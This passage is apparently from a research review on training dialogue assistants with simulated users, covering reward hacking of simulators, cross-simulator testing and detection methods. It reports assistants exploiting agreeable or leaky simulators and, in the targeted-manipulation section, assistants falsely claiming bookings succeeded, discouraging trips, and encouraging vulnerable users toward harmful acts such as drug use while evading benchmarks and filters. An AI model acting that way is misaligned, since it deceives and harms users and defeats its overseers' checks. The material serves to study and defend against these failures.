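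They also tested four of the systems on people, with 250 conversations each. From the systems trained on each simulator, they picked the one that did best with the agenda-based simulator and the one that did best with the neural simulator. In both pairs, the system picked using the simulator it had not trained on succeeded more often with people, by 93.4 to 91.8 percent in the neural-trained pair and 90.0 to 88.5 percent in the agenda-trained pair. With this many conversations, a difference of less than about five points could be due to chance, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

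The human results also show that a poor cross-simulator score can exaggerate the problem. The agenda-trained system succeeded with 90.0 percent of people but only 71.5 percent of the time with the neural simulator. Part of the difference may be that every participant's request could be fulfilled, while simulated users sometimes asked for restaurants that did not exist.

### The weaknesses an assistant can use

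The weaknesses an assistant can exploit in a simulated user depend on where its reward comes from. If the user's reaction affects the score, the assistant can exploit the user's agreeableness. When simulated users accept nearly any answer, criterion 2 rarely applies, and a judge sees a satisfied user at the end of most conversations. Without any training on simulated conversations, the assistant in the table above scored 68.5 with basic role-played users and 60.9 with learned ones.

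Real users are harder to satisfy, partly because they don't say up front what they want. *MIMESIS* used GPT-5.6 to label difficult user behaviour in 2,155 conversations whose human participants had also written down their thoughts. In about 41 percent of the labelled cases, the user judged an answer by a standard they had never stated. In another 13 percent, the user added or tightened requirements after the assistant had made progress. An assistant trained only with agreeable users gets no practice at noticing either behaviour.

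An assistant can score higher when the simulated user leaks the answer, even if a program checks the result. Developers often give the simulated user the correct solution so that it can react sensibly to mistakes, as Wang and colleagues did when training assistants for mathematics and document editing. They report that a prompted simulator tended to accept wrong work and reveal the answer too early, and that the assistant learned to exploit this permissiveness. They do not say how often either happened.

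Their reward came from comparing the final document or answer with the reference, so the simulator's approval alone did not increase it. A leak could increase it directly, because the assistant could copy whatever the simulator revealed. Leaking is therefore the more likely reason that the assistant edited documents worse after training with the prompted simulator than before. An agreeable simulator could still have done harm by accepting a poor draft and ending the conversation before the assistant improved it.

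Predictable phrasing lets an assistant rely on exact wording, as the low-temperature experiment may illustrate. If the simulated retired user always begins an empty objection with "But last winter", the assistant can learn to hold firm whenever it sees those words. It might then dismiss a real user who writes, "But last winter my doctor said I get strep every time", even though this user is reporting medical history that calls for a question.

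The last weakness is that many simulated users don't leave. The real busy parent gives up after two unhelpful replies, while a simulated one may answer questions indefinitely. If only the final result is graded, the assistant loses nothing by asking ten questions where two would do. In Wang and colleagues' editing task, the assistant trained with the prompted simulator generated about 4,000 tokens on average, compared with 2,470 for the untrained assistant and 2,270 for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The simulated user's patience may explain the extra length, but the study did not test this.

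### Manipulating the users most open to it

The exploits described so far stop working when a real person replaces the simulator. But an assistant can also learn to exploit weaknesses that some people share with the simulator. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using an eight-billion-parameter Llama chat model that already had safety training. Simulated users gave its replies a thumbs up or down, and each round of training made the approved kind of reply more likely.

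In one task, the assistant tries to book a flight or a table and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a thumbs down when told about it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead discouraged the user from making the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

In another task, which resembled therapy, some simulated users approved of replies that encouraged a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and the rest did not. Williams and colleagues reduced the approving users to 2 percent of the total. The assistant received a short background on each user, which implied that the approving users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest were independent. It learned to encourage the vulnerable users' harmful wishes and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this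 when the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. With 2 percent of users vulnerable, the assistant scored about the same on benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity as before training. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the training data.

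Filtering the training conversations with a second model worked better in some tasks and backfired in the booking task. The filter removed conversations in which the assistant lied, so the assistant stopped lying and more often steered users away from booking, a behavior the filter had trouble detecting. In the therapy task, the assistant learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

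Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and wrote the vulnerability into the users' instructions, so the experiment shows what training does when such users exist, not how common they are. Most conversations had one or two turns. Longer ones, with up to ten, made training unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. Harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to the small Llama model.

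Testing the assistant on other simulators would not necessarily catch this behaviour. If the new simulated users include trusting people who reward encouragement, the manipulation will work on them too, and the score will stay high. The developer has to check instead whether the assistant treats some users differently from others. For example, Williams and colleagues give the trained assistant two users who differ only in character and compare its replies.

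Later work has extended the concern to feedback from real users. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) finds that users with ordinary accounts can deliberately exploit the training, using a small amount of malicious feedback to make a model spread false information to everyone. It also cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI as a sign that learning from user feedback risks sycophancy. Suh and colleagues took the 2024 result as a warning about optimizing for a model's approval, so they used separate judges for WildBench, but they did not test for targeted manipulation.

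When a simulated user's private ratings set the reward, as in one of the 2026 methods for replacing the judge, the assistant is again rewarded for whatever pleases that user. A benchmark of average reply quality would not show whether the assistant treats a trusting minority of users differently.

### Changing the training

Raising the temperature prevented the late fall with GPT-4.1, but this was one comparison with one other simulator. A higher temperature varies the simulated user's wording and choices but doesn't correct its habits, so a customer who is much too agreeable at 0.1 will usually still be too agreeable at 1.0. Zeng and colleagues call the change only an initial step, and they did not test either copy on people.

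Suh and colleagues suggest training with several different models as users but did not try it. The closest they came was adding personas, so that one model played many kinds of user. This raised the assistant's scores with both learned simulators by 2.1 points but made no detectable difference on WildBench. They also note a known risk of variety among artificial partners, which is that in cooperative games, agents that learn together in a varied population can settle on private conventions that fail with people.

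Fine-tuning the simulator on human messages has the best support, because people preferred the assistant trained this way. But an assistant can still exploit such a simulator. Kreyssig and colleagues' neural simulator also learned from real users, and systems trained with it still became worse with the other simulator over time.

To keep a learned simulator accurate as the assistant changes, Suh and colleagues propose releasing the improved assistant from time to time, collecting new conversations with people, and retraining the simulator on them. Nobody appears to have tested this for a dialogue assistant. The nearest evidence is that Gul and colleagues' discriminator was harder to game when they kept retraining it. Another proposal is a simulator that estimates its own uncertainty, so that training can avoid conversations the simulator has little basis for continuing.

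A more direct defence against leaks is to withhold the information from the simulated user. Zeng and colleagues remove tool names, database structure and internal identifiers from the simulated customer's description, and they use the target database only for scoring. They did not measure how much this helped. Removing information also can't protect a fact that the simulated user needs to know, such as the result of the strep test in the parent example. A separate program could hold that result and give it to the simulated parent only after the assistant asks about tests.

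### Checking the result

Holding a simulator out of training helps a developer detect exploitation but doesn't prevent it. In the temperature experiment, a developer who watched only the training reward would have kept the final version of the assistant, while one who also watched its score with GPT-4.1 would have stopped around step 700. Choosing versions this way gradually makes the held-out simulator a less independent test, because the developer favors versions that score well with it, so the final test needs another held-out simulator.

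Adding more simulators to the test helps less than it seems. Suppose an assistant's true score with people is $S$ and its score with simulator $k$ is

$$\hat{S}_k = S + b + e_k,$$

where $b$ is an error that all the simulators share and $e_k$ is an independent error with average zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average over $K$ simulators has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

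Adding more simulators shrinks the second term but not the first. *MIMESIS* suggests how large the first can be by comparing simulators with people. When three leading commercial models from different companies played the user, the assistant's success rates were within two points of one another but about 20 points above its rate with people. All three models had been trained to be helpful assistants, which could explain why they were all easier to deal with than people.

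The five simulators that Suh and colleagues used have even more in common. All derive from the same Qwen model, and the two learned ones imitate users of the same chat service. Ranking first with all five is therefore much weaker evidence for an assistant than ranking first in five independent tests.

*MIMESIS* also compared an assistant trained with its own simulator to one trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulator. The first scored higher with all nine simulated users that neither had trained with, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 against 26.1. If the two assistants were equally good and the nine results independent, the chance of the first scoring higher all nine times would be 1 in 512. But all nine comparisons used the same two assistants, so one lucky training run could have produced every result. The study does not report how either assistant scored with the simulator it trained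 on, so it cannot show whether the weaker one had exploited GPT-5.5 or had just learned less from it.

Reading transcripts can reveal how an assistant earns its reward, which an average score cannot show. It would be the obvious way to check whether the low-temperature assistant was seeking hints. But rare behaviour is easy to miss. If an assistant manipulates 2 percent of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13 percent chance of including none of those users (0.98¹⁰⁰). Language models can read far more transcripts, but the one Williams and colleagues used often missed subtle steering, though it was good at spotting open encouragement of harm. Reading works better when the sample concentrates on conversations with large rewards or with users who have something in common.

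*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) uses a different diagnostic, for a model that writes strategies whose consequences a simulator works out. The researchers collected 441 pairs of plans, each pair written for the same prompt, with one plan that had scored and one that had not. The model could not reliably tell which plan the scoring system would prefer. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had not simply learned the simulator's preferences. The evidence is limited, because reinforcement learning can instil a habit that a model cannot describe or predict. Correct predictions would be a clearer warning. Human annotators also checked the simulator, and in 79 of 92 judgments they agreed with its reading of which actions a plan involved.

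Only tests with people measure the gap directly, but they can miss manipulation that targets a small group. The study by Suh and colleagues had about 90 participants for each pair of assistants. If 2 percent of people were vulnerable, a sample that size would include only about two of them, too few to reveal targeted manipulation. Recruiting vulnerable people to talk to an assistant that may manipulate them would be hard to justify, so simulated users and close reading are still needed to detect this manipulation.

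Periodically testing the assistant with people during training would show when an exploit begins to do harm, but none of these studies did so. Kreyssig and colleagues came closest. In their human tests, the best system had trained for only 1,000 conversations and did slightly better than one trained for 4,000. To limit the cost, a developer could run human tests only when scores with a held-out simulator have begun to fall while training reward is still rising.
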